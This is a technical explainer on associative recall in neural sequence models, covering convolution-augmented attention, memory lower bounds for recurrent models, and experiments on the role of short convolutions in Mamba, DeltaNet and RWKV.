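For a weight of 99%, $e^\lambda$ must equal $99(L-1)$. At 1,024 tokens this gives $\lambda = \ln(99 \times 1{,}023)$, or about 11.5. A trained layer keeps the same scale when the text gets longer, so the weight falls as follows.

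| Length in tokens | Weight on the right token when $\lambda$ = 11.5 | Scale needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.9% | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | 99% | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 18.4 |

When the right answer gets 50% of the weight, the output is still closest to it if the other half is spread over thousands of different tokens. At a million tokens, though, any token that made up more than about 10% of the text would outweigh the right answer. Embeddings that are not at right angles to each other would cause errors sooner, because some wrong positions would score above zero.

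### What the length theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about length generalization, which is keeping accuracy on sequences longer than those seen in training. The theorem covers every CAT layer of a certain kind that does recall nearly perfectly at one length, including layers that nobody constructed by hand. It makes three sets of assumptions:

- Only the values have a filter. The filter can look both backward and forward, and none of its weights are negative.
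- There is no positional encoding, all embeddings have length 1, and no two of them point in the same or opposite directions.
- For every possible sequence of length $L$, the output is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the correct embedding, where $\varepsilon/\Delta$ is at most a constant divided by $L$. The number $\Delta$ measures how distinct the two most similar embeddings are.

For sequences of any other length $L'$, the theorem then bounds the distance between the output $f(X)$ and the correct embedding $y$:

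$$\lVert y - f(X)\rVert \le R\,L'\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta},$$

where $R$ is another constant. It also shows that the filter must put nearly all its weight on the next token, and that the attention must fall almost entirely on the two occurrences of the query. In other words, every good solution of this kind is close to the value delay.

The proof uses sequences in which the query appears at the end and at one earlier position, and a single other token fills the remaining positions. Moving the earlier query tests each filter weight in turn. For example, a filter that put much weight on the token three places ahead would add the wrong token to the output in one of these sequences. Because the weights can't be negative, another error can't cancel this one out. Filters in real models can have negative weights, and Xu and colleagues found that some of their shift weights became negative in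 training.

Li and colleagues conclude that the ability to recall carries over to all other lengths, but their bound on the error grows in proportion to $L'$. A layer with a tiny error at 128 tokens will have a small error at 1,024, but at some greater length the bound becomes too large to be informative. The scale calculation shows that this is a real limit as well as a weakness of the proof. Going from 1,024 tokens to 100,000 makes the sequence about 98 times as long. If the misplaced weight grew in proportion to length, it would rise from 1% to 98%, but it actually rises to 50%. The theorem therefore guarantees that recall declines gradually and doesn't collapse just beyond the training length. To recall reliably at a given length, a model must have a small enough error at the length it trained on.

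The assumptions also limit where the theorem applies. The filter has to look ahead, so the theorem describes the solution that leaks answers in next-token training. Li and colleagues extend it to N-gram recall, again with values that look ahead, but prove no such result for filters on the keys. A perfect test score doesn't establish that the error is small enough for the theorem to apply, because an output can be nearest to the right embedding and still be some distance from it. The theorem also assumes a layer that already does recall, and Li and colleagues leave open when training will find one.

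### Selective copying

Another theorem shows that one CAT layer can do selective copying if no signal token occurs twice. Here the layer filters the queries with weights $1, \rho, \rho^2, \dots$, where $\rho$ is slightly below 1, so the query vector becomes a summary of the whole sequence that gives older tokens less weight. The layer ignores noise tokens and attends to the signal token with the smallest share in the summary.

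For the sequence a n n c n k followed by the marker, with $\rho = 0.9$, the shares of a, c and k are 0.53, 0.73 and 0.90. The layer outputs a because it has the smallest share. Appending this a to the sequence raises the share of a to 1.48, and c now has the smallest share at 0.66. The layer outputs c next, then k.

This filter is long because it must cover the whole text, and its weights differ only slightly from one token to the next. The proof sets $\rho$ so that the weights fall only by half over the longest text, so for 1,000 tokens each weight is 0.07% smaller than the one before. A shorter filter that covers only the tokens already copied also works if the model has a simple positional encoding to show which of the remaining tokens comes first. In experiments with 16 signal tokens, one-layer CAT models and one-layer versions of Mamba, a recurrent model, scored nearly 100%, while other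 one-layer models did worse.

### Experiments on MQAR

Li and colleagues tested recall on MQAR with a vocabulary of about 8,000 symbols. Sequences of 64 to 512 tokens contained 16 to 128 key-value pairs, and the model had to answer a query for every key. They compared one-layer CAT models with filters of width 3 against two-layer models of other kinds, including ordinary attention and Mamba, at model widths of 32, 64 and 128. The one-layer CAT reached 100% accuracy in every setting, which no two-layer model did.

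It did equally well on the two-token version of the task, with up to 40 pairs in 256 tokens. A width of 3 is just enough for the key-delay solution when $N = 2$, and three-token cues would need a width of 4 with that solution.

To test length generalization, they trained on sequences of 128 tokens and tested on lengths from 32 to 1,024. CAT's accuracy stayed at 100%, while every other model's fell sharply as the sequences grew. The scale calculation suggests this is a fairly mild test for CAT. A layer with just enough scale to put 99% of the weight on the right token at 128 tokens would still put 92% there at 1,024, so a model can pass without any special ability to handle long sequences.

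The reported accuracies are the best of three runs, or of five in the length tests, so they show that training can find a good one-layer solution but not how often it does. They may also make ordinary attention look weaker than it is. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' two-layer attention models rose and fell irregularly with sequence length, which they attributed to difficulties in training. Okpekpe and Orvieto's two-layer attention models solved MQAR at every length they tried, although with fewer pairs per sequence. The comparison therefore supports the claim that convolution makes recall easier to learn more strongly than the claim that two ordinary layers can't do it.

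The length tests also compare different ways of representing position. CAT can do the task with no positional encoding because its filter supplies the only information about order it needs. Ordinary attention has to get that information from an encoding, which may work badly at positions beyond those used in training. Li and colleagues cite a two-layer construction that avoids this problem. Its positional scheme restricts some heads to the most recent few tokens, and it can do recall at lengths beyond those in training. Their attention models therefore fail partly because of the positional encoding.

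### An independent check

Okpekpe and Orvieto added convolutions to the one-layer attention models that had failed in their own MQAR experiments, and varied which inputs had one.

| Inputs with a convolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Queries, keys and values | 99% |
| Keys only | 99% |
| Values only | 99% |
| Queries only | 2% |

This confirms the main result in a separate set of experiments. The 2% for ordinary attention is again close to random guessing among the values in the context, and the hardest setting has 64 of them.

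The results for keys and queries match the theory's predictions. With a filter on the keys, the key vector at each value's position includes information about the key that came before it. A filter on the queries only adds information from the final cue's neighbours to its query vector, and each key and value vector in the list still comes from a single token.

The success with values only is harder to explain. With a causal filter, the value vector at the earlier B contains B and the token before it, so a match there returns the wrong neighbour. A filter centred on the current token would also cover the next one and could use the value delay. Okpekpe and Orvieto do not say which kind they used, but a centred filter seems likely. Such a filter could have leaked the answers if they followed the queries in the input. But then a filter on the queries alone should also have worked, because the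 model could have searched for an earlier copy of the answer and returned it. The queries-only filter reached just 2%, so a leak seems unlikely. If the filter was centred, the keys-only result still carries over to ordinary next-token prediction, but the values-only result does not.

### How far the filter must reach

In all these solutions, the filter has to be long enough to reach from the value back to its key. In MQAR the value comes directly after the key, so two weights are enough. If one word always stands between them, as in "A is 4", the delay must be two steps and the filter needs three weights.

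Varying distances are a problem even within the filter's reach. Suppose a text contains both "A is 4" and "B 3". The filter $[0\;\;1\;\;1]$ covers both distances, but it puts A into the key vectors of both "is" and "4". When A appears again, it matches both positions equally, so the head returns an average of their value vectors. The layer could learn to give numbers more weight than words like "is", since a filter can also include the current token in the key vector. But it can't use the surrounding words to determine which of several plausible tokens belongs to A.

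If filler tokens put every key further from its value than the filter can reach, no key or value vector contains information about both, and the lower bound for one-layer attention applies again. A single layer with a short convolution therefore solves recall only when each value is near its key. To connect a name with a fact stated a sentence later, a model needs something else, such as another layer.

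## Convolution without attention

In a layer that combines convolution and attention, convolution moves each key one place to the right and attention does the searching. Removing attention would reduce computation but leave the searching to convolution as well. Convolution can do this in principle, but it is poorly suited to searching because its filter weights are the same for every text. Recurrent models avoid that problem, but their fixed-size memory creates another.

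### Recall at one distance

A gated convolution can do recall easily if the key is always the same distance behind the query. In A 4 B 3 A, for example, the last A (the query) comes four places after the first (the key). Each vocabulary item can have its own coordinate, so that a token's vector has a 1 in that coordinate and 0 everywhere else.

The first layer delays the sequence by four places, which brings the first A to the position of the last, and multiplies the delayed vector by the current one. The product contains a 1 if the two tokens are equal and only zeros if they differ. A linear map turns that 1 into a vector of ones, which can act as a switch. The second layer delays the original sequence by three places, which brings the 4 to the position of the last A, and multiplies it by the switch, so the output is 4. Where there is no match, the switch and the output are both zero.

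In A 4 B 3 B, the key is two places back, so a delay of four misses it. Adding a delay of two to the same filter doesn't help, because the first layer would then detect a match at one of the two distances without recording which, and the second layer would fetch both the 3 and the 4. The model needs separate coordinates for each distance, and the number of possible distances grows with the length of the text. Arora and colleagues found that trained gated convolutions seem to learn approximate solutions that cover only some of the distances.

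### BaseConv

To prove results about all gated convolutions at once, Arora and colleagues defined a minimal one called BaseConv:

$$y = (uW + b_1) \odot (h * u + b_2).$$

Here $u$ is the table of token vectors, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\odot$ is multiplication entry by entry. The left factor applies a learned matrix $W$ to each token separately. The right factor brings in earlier tokens through a filter $h$ that is as long as the text and has separate weights for each column. The tables $b_1$ and $b_2$ contain learned constants. If $W$ is zero and $b_1$ is all ones, the layer is a plain convolution.

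BaseConv and Hyena can each simulate the other with only a constant factor more parameters. BaseConv can also simulate the wider class, which includes H3, RWKV and RetNet, with a polylogarithmic factor more, meaning some power of $\log N$.

Arora and colleagues also proved that BaseConv is equivalent to arithmetic circuits, which are calculations that use only addition and multiplication. A circuit's size is its number of operations, and its depth is the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Any circuit of size $s$ and depth $\Delta$ has an equivalent BaseConv model with $s\Delta$ parameters and $\Delta$ layers, up to polylogarithmic factors. The convolutions do the additions, and the gates do the multiplications. BaseConv can therefore compute any polynomial. Recall can be written as a polynomial, so fixed filters can represent it. The remaining question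 is how many layers and how much width they need.

### Many layers at low cost

An ordinary program would solve MQAR by reading the text in order, storing the pairs in a search tree and looking up each query in about $\log N$ steps. This is fast, but each step depends on the previous one, so a network that copied the program would need about $N$ layers.

Arora and colleagues found a way to do the lookups in parallel. Their algorithm cuts the text in half, sorts the keys in the first half, and looks up every query from the second half in the sorted list by binary search. It does the same within each half, each quarter and so on. Exactly one cut separates each query from each earlier key, so the algorithm finds every match, and it can process all the cuts at the same time.

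Writing this as a circuit gives a BaseConv model that solves MQAR with about $N\log c$ parameters and operations for a vocabulary of $c$ symbols, again up to polylogarithmic factors. Attention needs about $N^2$ comparisons. The drawback is that this construction has many layers. The circuit's depth is on the order of $\log d \cdot \log^2 N$, and converting it to BaseConv multiplies this by the logarithm of the circuit's width. For 512 tokens of 13 bits each, this gives about 4,800 layers if every constant factor is 1. The theorem gives an upper bound, so a much shallower solution could exist.

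Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, proved a limit in the other direction. Each BaseConv layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, so it can at most double the degree of the polynomial that the model computes. After $L$ layers the degree is at most $2^L$. Now write each token as $d = \log_2 c$ bits. To test whether a query $q$ equals a key $k$ and, if so, return a bit $v$ of the value, the model has to compute

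$$v\prod_{b=1}^{d}\big(q_b k_b + (1-q_b)(1-k_b)\big),$$

which has degree $2d+1$. No polynomial of lower degree gives the same answers on all strings of bits, so $2^L$ must be at least $2d+1$. With 8,192 symbols, $d$ is 13 and the degree is 27, which requires five layers.

This means that no fixed number of layers is enough for every vocabulary, whereas attention needs only a constant number. But the bound grows so slowly that a vocabulary of 65,536 symbols requires six layers, and language models have dozens. The bound also depends on encoding the symbols in binary, because one multiplication is enough to test for a match when each symbol has its own coordinate. The proof covers only BaseConv layers, while trained models have feed-forward networks between them, which are usually not low-degree polynomials.

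### Filters that depend on the text

The number of layers can stay constant if the model computes its filters from the text. In the MQAR example with five queries, the distances from query to key are 10, 8, 8, 8 and 16, so three shifts are enough. Arora and colleagues find them by autocorrelation, which compares the sequence with shifted copies of itself and counts the matches at each shift. The model then builds a filter for each of the shifts with the most matches and runs the two-step procedure for all of them in parallel. With $t$ different distances, this takes a constant number of layers and about $tNc$ parameters.

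The saving disappears if nearly every query has its own distance, because $t$ then grows with $N$. A more serious problem for language modelling is that autocorrelation uses the whole sequence, including later tokens. Arora and colleagues say that such filters are hard to make causal, and that adding a little attention is simpler and perhaps more efficient. This reasoning led to their hybrids, which nearly closed the perplexity gap on real text.

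### What two trained layers needed

The MQAR experiments gave a clearer result than the theorems. A width of 64 was enough for two-layer attention models at every sequence length, while two-layer gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the length. These convolutional models are sensitive to the learning rate, but the result held for BaseConv, H3, Hyena and RWKV even with the best of four rates.

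At that width, a gated convolution no longer saves computation. For 512 tokens, a single linear map in a layer of width 512 takes 134 million multiplications. An entire attention layer of width 64 takes about 42 million, including the scores, weighted sums and four matrices.

When BaseConv used filters that a program had built by comparing the tokens directly, the width it needed was almost independent of sequence length. Filters from autocorrelation also helped, but less. The rest of the model stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the fixed filters were the obstacle.

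Arora and colleagues write that both theory and experiment show that the width a model needs grows with sequence length. But the theorem they cite is the one for models with many layers, and it proves only that a certain size is enough. The growth in width was found in experiments on two-layer models, and it fits the argument that each distance needs its own coordinates. A deeper gated convolution might need less width.

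### A memory that must hold every pair

A long convolution generally has to keep the whole text, because its filter may give weight to any earlier token. Some filters avoid this. With weights $1, \rho, \rho^2, \dots$, the output is a running sum,

$$s_t = \rho\, s_{t-1} + x_t,$$

and the model needs only the latest value of $s$. State space models use filters of this kind, which lets them run as recurrent models with a fixed-size memory. But that memory must then contain everything the model may later have to recall.

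This can be proved with the INDEX problem, in which Bob must recover any one of Alice's bits from her message. The proof is more direct than the one for one-layer attention. For the bits 1, 0, 1, Alice gives the model the pairs "1 1 2 0 3 1", in which each key is the position of a bit and each value is the bit itself. She then sends Bob the contents of the model's memory. Bob runs the model from that state, with the position of the bit he wants as the query, and reads the answer from its output. Because the memory is Alice's entire message, it must have at least as many bits as her string.

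*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) states the result as $m \ge N/p$, where $m$ is the number of values in memory, $p$ is the number of bits in each and $N$ is the number of one-bit items to look up. A model that stores 16-bit values therefore needs at least 62,500 of them to look up a million items. The bound holds for any number of parameters and any rule for updating memory, even one that differs at each position. Arora and colleagues (2024) apply the same argument to MQAR, and their version holds even if the model is wrong up to a third of the time.

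Adding layers does not remove this limit the way a second layer removed the one-layer limit for attention. Alice sends the memory of every layer, so extra layers help only by adding memory.

The 2024 paper also derives that the sum of Mamba's width and state dimension must grow in proportion to the number of pairs. This appears to undercount the memory. Mamba stores one number for each combination of width and state coordinates, so the argument implies only that the product of the two dimensions must grow in the same proportion.

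### Copying and writing out steps

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar limit by counting. Suppose a model reads $L$ random tokens from an alphabet of $D$ symbols and must then repeat them. There are $D^L$ possible texts. The model's output after reading depends only on its memory, so a memory with $|S|$ possible states can produce at most $|S|$ different outputs. The model can therefore repeat at most a fraction $|S|/D^L$ of the texts correctly. If its memory is more than one bit short of $L\log_2 D$ bits, it fails more than half the time.

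A Transformer can copy a text by repeated N-gram recall, using the last $n$ tokens as the cue for the next one. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer, with a width of the order of $n\log D$, that copies texts of up to $D^n$ tokens this way. It makes errors only if some run of $n$ tokens repeats.

They also point out that models may be far from this limit in practice. A memory of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet when they trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. A string of 300 letters contains only about 1,400 bits, so Mamba's difficulty was probably in learning to use its memory, not in the memory's size. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the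 strings got longer, while the Transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that a recurrent model cannot make up for a small memory in recall by writing out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought. The model computes each step from its memory, so Bob could generate all the steps from Alice's message, and they would contain nothing new about her bits. If the memory grows more slowly than the text, recall must fail once the text is long enough, however many steps the model writes. A Transformer with a fixed number of parameters can do the task if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the length.

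The same limit affects tasks that don't look like recall. Wen and colleagues show that a recurrent model needs memory proportional to the number of nodes to decide whether a graph is a tree, because an edge late in the list may matter only in combination with an early one. In their experiments with small models, Mamba with chain of thought did better on graphs of 16 nodes than on graphs of 32 or 64.

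They then looked for the smallest addition that would close the gap. Either a tool that searches the text for patterns or one Transformer layer at the end of the network is enough. With either addition and chain of thought, a recurrent model can represent a solution to any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A tool that does associative recall for the model is not enough. For example, if every second token of a text is the same and the question is which token stands at position 500, looking up what follows a given token doesn't help.

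### What these results say about Transformers

A Transformer also needs memory, since it stores vectors for every token. Jelassi and colleagues note that the memory it uses for copying is within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

Bhattamishra and colleagues measure a Transformer's size by its parameters and do not count these stored vectors. They justify this by saying that researchers usually compare models with equal numbers of parameters. They report that, by this measure, a two-layer Transformer of logarithmic size can find the nearest neighbour of a query among labelled examples and return its label, while a recurrent model needs linear size. Associative recall is the special case in which the nearest neighbour is identical to the query.

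Recurrent models have an advantage on other tasks. A recurrent model of constant size can check whether brackets balance if the nesting depth is limited, because it only has to store which brackets are open. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a one-layer Transformer must grow in proportion to the length of the text to do the same task.

### How well models use their memory

To measure the trade-off, Arora and colleagues varied the memory of each model. They trained the models on MQAR sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs and tested them on 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Their own design, Based, combines ordinary attention over a short window with linear attention. Linear attention replaces the exponential in attention's formula with a product of one term from the query vector and one from the key vector. All earlier tokens then fit into a running sum of fixed size, so linear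 attention works as a recurrent model.

The table uses their formulas for one layer of width $d = 128$ at a length of $N = 1{,}024$, which are among the settings they tested.

| Layer | Formula | Numbers in memory | Grows with the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | $2dN$ | 262,144 | yes |
| Hyena | $dN$ | 131,072 | yes |
| Based, 16 features | $153(d+1)$ | 19,737 | no |
| Attention over 64 tokens | $2d \times 64$ | 16,384 | no |
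| Mamba, state dimension 16 | $2d \times 16$ | 4,096 | no |
| H3, state dimension 32 | $d \times 32$ | 4,096 | no |

Within each architecture, more memory almost always meant higher accuracy. Attention achieved perfect accuracy. Among the older designs with limited memory, Mamba was the most accurate for the amount of memory it used, and Based was more accurate still. Hyena and H3 were far less accurate than other models with the same amount of memory.

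Hyena's result shows that memory is not the only constraint. Hyena does badly because its filters are fixed. The INDEX argument doesn't explain the result, since Hyena stores half as many numbers as attention and its memory grows with the text.

The other models also fell well short of the theoretical limit. With 8,192 possible values, each one takes 13 bits, so 256 pairs contain $256 \times 13 = 3{,}328$ bits. A memory of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, about 20 times as many. Part of the shortfall may come from testing the models on longer sequences with more pairs than they saw in training.

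*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* describes a circuit that a trained Mamba model might use to fill its memory. A short convolution first pairs each token with the one before it. For each key-value pair, the model then adds a small table to its memory, the product of the compressed value and the compressed key. When a query arrives, the model compresses it the same way and multiplies the memory by it. The result is the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how closely its key resembles the query.

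If all the compressed keys were at right angles, only the right value would survive. That would take as many dimensions as there are symbols. With fewer dimensions, the keys overlap slightly and every wrong pair adds some noise. The noise from different pairs mostly cancels, so it grows with the square root of the number of pairs, but the right answer must still beat the largest noise among all $V$ symbols. For $n$ pairs, a model of width $D$ and state dimension $M$ succeeds with high probability if

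$$M D \text{ is at least of the order of } n \log V.$$

The memory needed doubles when the number of pairs doubles, or when the number of symbols grows from a thousand to a million. Since storing the values takes $n\log_2 V$ bits, this scheme's memory use is within a constant factor of the minimum. The accuracies of trained, simplified Mamba layers follow the predicted curve, but fitting the curve to the full model requires an additional constant that the theory doesn't supply.

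Zhou places these limits in an "impossibility triangle". No model can combine constant computation per token, constant-size memory, and recall of a number of pairs proportional to the length of the text. Zhou classifies 52 architectures and finds that none has all three properties.

By the definitions in Zhou's paper, constant memory and proportional recall exclude each other, although Zhou writes that any two of the triangle's properties are compatible. They conflict because no amount of computation can recover a pair that the memory no longer contains. Limiting computation per token does not rule out recall in this way, since a program with a hash table can store every pair and still find any of them in roughly constant time. A designer who wants full recall must therefore accept a growing memory, but may be able to search it with less computation than attention uses.

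### Convolution to find the block, attention to read it

Li and colleagues propose a design along these lines called Landmark CAT. It keeps the whole text and uses a long convolution to narrow down the search:

1. Divide the text of $L$ tokens into blocks of $B$ tokens. A filter with $B$ equal weights adds up the key vectors in each block, and the sum becomes the block's landmark.
2. Compare the query with every landmark and choose the block with the highest score.
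3. Apply ordinary attention to the chosen block and the query's own block.

For each query, this takes about $L/B + 2B$ comparisons instead of $L$.

The first step can fail because a landmark mixes $B$ tokens together. Suppose the query's vector has length 1 and the other tokens are independent random vectors of about the same length. The landmark of the right block contains an exact copy of the query, which adds 1 to its score. The landmark of a wrong block gets only noise, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{B/d}$. The largest of $L/B$ such noise terms is about $\sqrt{2\ln(L/B)}$ standard deviations. The right block wins if this is below 1, which gives

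$$d > 2B\ln(L/B).$$

Li and colleagues prove that recall succeeds with high probability when the width is somewhat above this value and fails when it is somewhat below. In simulations with about a million tokens, the width needed for recall rose with block size almost exactly as predicted.

A text of 1,048,576 tokens divides into 32,768 blocks of 32 tokens. The natural logarithm of 32,768 is about 10.4, so the width must exceed $2 \times 32 \times 10.4$, or about 665. The query then needs about 32 times fewer comparisons than with full attention.

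Larger blocks reduce the number of landmarks but require a wider model, which cancels most of the saving. With blocks of 1,024, there are only 1,024 landmarks, but the width must exceed 14,196. Each comparison takes $d$ multiplications, so searching the landmarks takes about 14.5 million multiplications per query, compared with 21.8 million for blocks of 32. Landmark CAT is therefore useful mainly for a model that is already wide for other reasons, and the block size should suit that width.

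The condition also assumes that the tokens in a block are unrelated. In real text, a wrong block may contain many words similar to the query, and their contributions would add up instead of cancelling. The condition covers only a single fixed query, and Li and colleagues show that handling a range of possible queries takes more width. They set the weights by hand for the analysis and did not try the design on real text.

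## Short convolutions inside Mamba and other recurrent models

A recurrent model can recall a pair only if its memory links the key to the value. Because the two arrive as separate tokens, some part of the model has to bring them together. The recurrent models Mamba, Based and DeltaNet come close to attention on recall. In each Mamba layer, the input passes through a short convolution, four tokens wide by default, before it reaches the recurrent part. The version of Based discussed here alternates short-convolution layers with linear-attention layers. DeltaNet is known for its update rule, which erases part of what the memory holds under a key vector before writing something new there.

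The short convolution is an obvious candidate for the part that links keys to values. When researchers removed it from recurrent models, recall collapsed in most experiments but hardly changed in one.

### Corrupting a key and restoring it

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked inside trained models to see where the models link each key to its value. (This is a different Arora from the lead author of *Zoology*.) They trained two-layer models on recall with 8,192 symbols and 32 key-value pairs per sequence. Keys and values came from separate vocabularies, and each sequence ended with a divider and a single query.

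Suppose the list contains B 3 and the query is B, so the correct answer is 3. The researchers first run the model on the intact sequence and save its internal vectors. Then they replace the B in the list with another symbol, and the model no longer answers correctly. They run this corrupted sequence again, but overwrite one vector between the two layers with the saved one. If the model answers 3 again, that vector held the information the second layer uses to produce the answer.

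The position that restores the right answer shows how much of the lookup the first layer did. If it is the value's position, the first layer copied the key there, as a previous-token head does. If it is the query's position, the first layer had already found the answer. If it is the key's position, the second layer did the whole lookup. The table gives the average probability of the right answer at width 256.

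| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 8% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 85% |
| Hyena | 30% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 30% |

Attention and Based store each key at its value's position, then search for the matching key in the second layer. Mamba and DeltaNet complete the recall in the first layer. Tests with one-layer models confirm this. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba answered correctly 96% of the time, slightly more often than the two-layer version, while one-layer attention failed.

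### What the convolution does in Mamba

Because Mamba does everything within one layer, Aryaman Arora and colleagues also had to restore vectors inside the layer, directly after the convolution. Ten of their trained Mamba models could do the task to some degree. In nine, restoring the vector at the next key recovered the answer. In the tenth, restoring the vector at the value in the second layer recovered it.

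A filter of four tokens makes it possible to store a pair at the next key. In B 3 C, the convolved vector at C can contain C, 3 and B, so the recurrent part can write "B goes with 3" to memory when it reaches C. The exact position probably doesn't matter, because Mamba still learned the task with a filter of two tokens, which carries B only as far as the 3. With a filter of one token, or none, recall fell to nearly zero.

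*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* reports a similar result for one-layer models with 16 pairs and 128 symbols. Recall stayed at 100% as the experiments removed, one after another, the gate, the activation function, and the decay that normally weakens older information. It was still 100% with the convolution filter cut to two tokens, but it dropped to 6% with one token, which is the rate for guessing among 16 values.

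Theory also suggests that the recurrent part can be simple if the rest of the layer helps. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) derives solutions to MQAR for the Mamba architecture with three different recurrent parts. One of these parts, S4D, is an older design that applies the same update rule to every token.

A short convolution is not enough by itself, since Hyena contains one and reached only 30%. The filter also seems to need to be short in practice, because Based failed when Aryaman Arora and colleagues gave it a long convolution instead. A long filter can represent a delay of one step, so the failure came from what the model learned.

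### A Mamba that recalls without convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto got the opposite result. They removed the convolution from a one-layer Mamba in the same experiments in which adding one let one-layer attention succeed, and Mamba's accuracy on MQAR fell only from 99% to 98%. Accuracy was also 98% when they instead removed the gate, or replaced the whole Mamba block with its recurrent part, called S6, followed by a feed-forward network. They concluded that Mamba's ability to recall comes from S6 itself.

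This seems impossible at first because, without a convolution, each token's contribution to memory depends on that token alone. If nothing decays, the memory is the sum of these contributions, so A 4 B 3 and A 3 B 4 produce the same memory. A layer that then receives B must give the same answer in both cases.

Decay changes this. Let the memory be a single number $s$, let $w$ be what a token adds, and let $a$ be the factor by which it shrinks everything already there:

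$$s_t = a(x_t)\,s_{t-1} + w(x_t).$$

After the two sequences, the memory holds

$$\text{A 4 B 3:}\quad a_4a_Ba_3\,w_A + a_Ba_3\,w_4 + a_3\,w_B + w_3,$$

$$\text{A 3 B 4:}\quad a_3a_Ba_4\,w_A + a_Ba_4\,w_3 + a_4\,w_B + w_4.$$

The contribution of B is multiplied by $a_3$ in one case and by $a_4$ in the other, so the memory differs according to which value followed B. Mamba computes a separate factor for every combination of channel and state coordinate, which gives it many factors to use. But later tokens multiply the same contribution by their own factors, and the model has to separate their effects.

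Mamba can therefore distinguish the two orders without a convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto's model may rely on this, but they did not trace how it finds the answer. The argument does explain the 6% in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. That study removed the decay before the convolution, so its last model had no way to record order. The result shows only that recall needs either the decay or the convolution.

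A newer design, Mamba-3, builds a two-token convolution into the recurrence itself. As Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, describe it, the update has the form

$$s_t = a_t\,s_{t-1} + b_t\,w_{t-1} + c_t\,w_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is again a token's contribution, which is its content written to a place in memory that a second vector determines. The model computes $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the data. The middle term adds the previous token's contribution again, with a weight that depends on the current token, so a value can mark the contribution of its own key and no other. Unlike a delay filter, the update doesn't directly store a value under its key, because the content and the place in $w_{t-1}$ come from the same token. Still, Lahoti and colleagues report that this term, together with learned biases on the vectors that determine where the model writes and reads, can replace the separate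 short convolution in language models.

### The same memory with and without convolution

Mamba, Based and DeltaNet differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what the convolution contributes. Boesch and Wee (2026) changed one part at a time in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*. All their models had one layer, a width of 32 and a memory of 1,024 numbers. The convolution was four tokens wide and added about 500 parameters to a model of roughly 29,000, but it added no memory. The models saw a list of key-value pairs and then several queried keys, and had to fill in masked answers drawn from 26 possible values.

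The table gives the average accuracy with 32 pairs, before any tuning of learning rates for individual models.

| Recurrent part | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 15% | 59% |
| RWKV-7 with its erasing step switched off | 39% | 96% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 52% | 98% |
| RWKV-7 | 65% | 99% |

The convolution helped every model, and by more than any other change. It also made the choice of update rule much less important. For example, RWKV-7 has an erasing step similar to DeltaNet's, which added about 26 points without a convolution but only three with one.

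To check that the models used the pairs in the sequence, Boesch and Wee shuffled the values among the keys and counted how often a model still gave the old answer. The models almost never did, so the accuracies reflect recall rather than a preference for certain values.

Mamba-2 without its convolution did badly even on short lists. In a smaller set of runs, it scored 58% with 8 pairs, 23% with 16 and 17% with 32, and tuning the learning rate did not help. Tuning did raise Gated DeltaNet's score without a convolution, from 52% to 87%, but the tuned version with a convolution scored 99.9%. Plain DeltaNet, which has no decay and was also run without a convolution, solved lists of 16 pairs perfectly. So not every recurrent model needs a convolution for recall, at least on short lists.

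These results fit the idea that a model without a convolution needs some other way for a token to change what earlier tokens left in memory. Mamba-2 has only one decay factor per head, so a value can leave very little information on its key. RWKV-7 without erasing, which has a separate factor for each coordinate, did better. DeltaNet, where what a token erases depends on what is already in memory, did better still. This is also a conjecture, because the models differ in other ways. Boesch and Wee's version of Mamba-2 was also weaker than the official one, which scored 87% with its convolution under the same conditions and 96% after tuning.

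### What could reconcile the results

| Study | Layers | Queries | Pairs | Symbols | Accuracy without convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aryaman Arora and colleagues, Mamba | 2 | one | 32 | 8,192 | near 0% |
| Okpekpe and Orvieto, Mamba | 1 | many | 4 to 64 | 8,192 | 98% |
| *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, no decay | 1 | many | 16 | 128 | 6% |
| Boesch and Wee, Mamba-2 | 1 | many | 16 | 26 values | 23% |

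The last two rows are easier to reconcile with the 98%. One model had no decay, and the other had a much simpler form of it, a small memory and a width of only 32. The masked answers may also have hurt accuracy. If the masked slot comes after the queried key, as the task description suggests, a model without a convolution computes its query vector from the mask instead of the key. Okpekpe and Orvieto's models answer at the query itself.

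The results in the first two rows do conflict, since both are for Mamba with its decay intact and the same number of symbols. Some differences between the two studies should have helped the models that failed. Those models had two layers instead of one, and their keys and values came from separate vocabularies, so the model could tell a token's role from the token itself.

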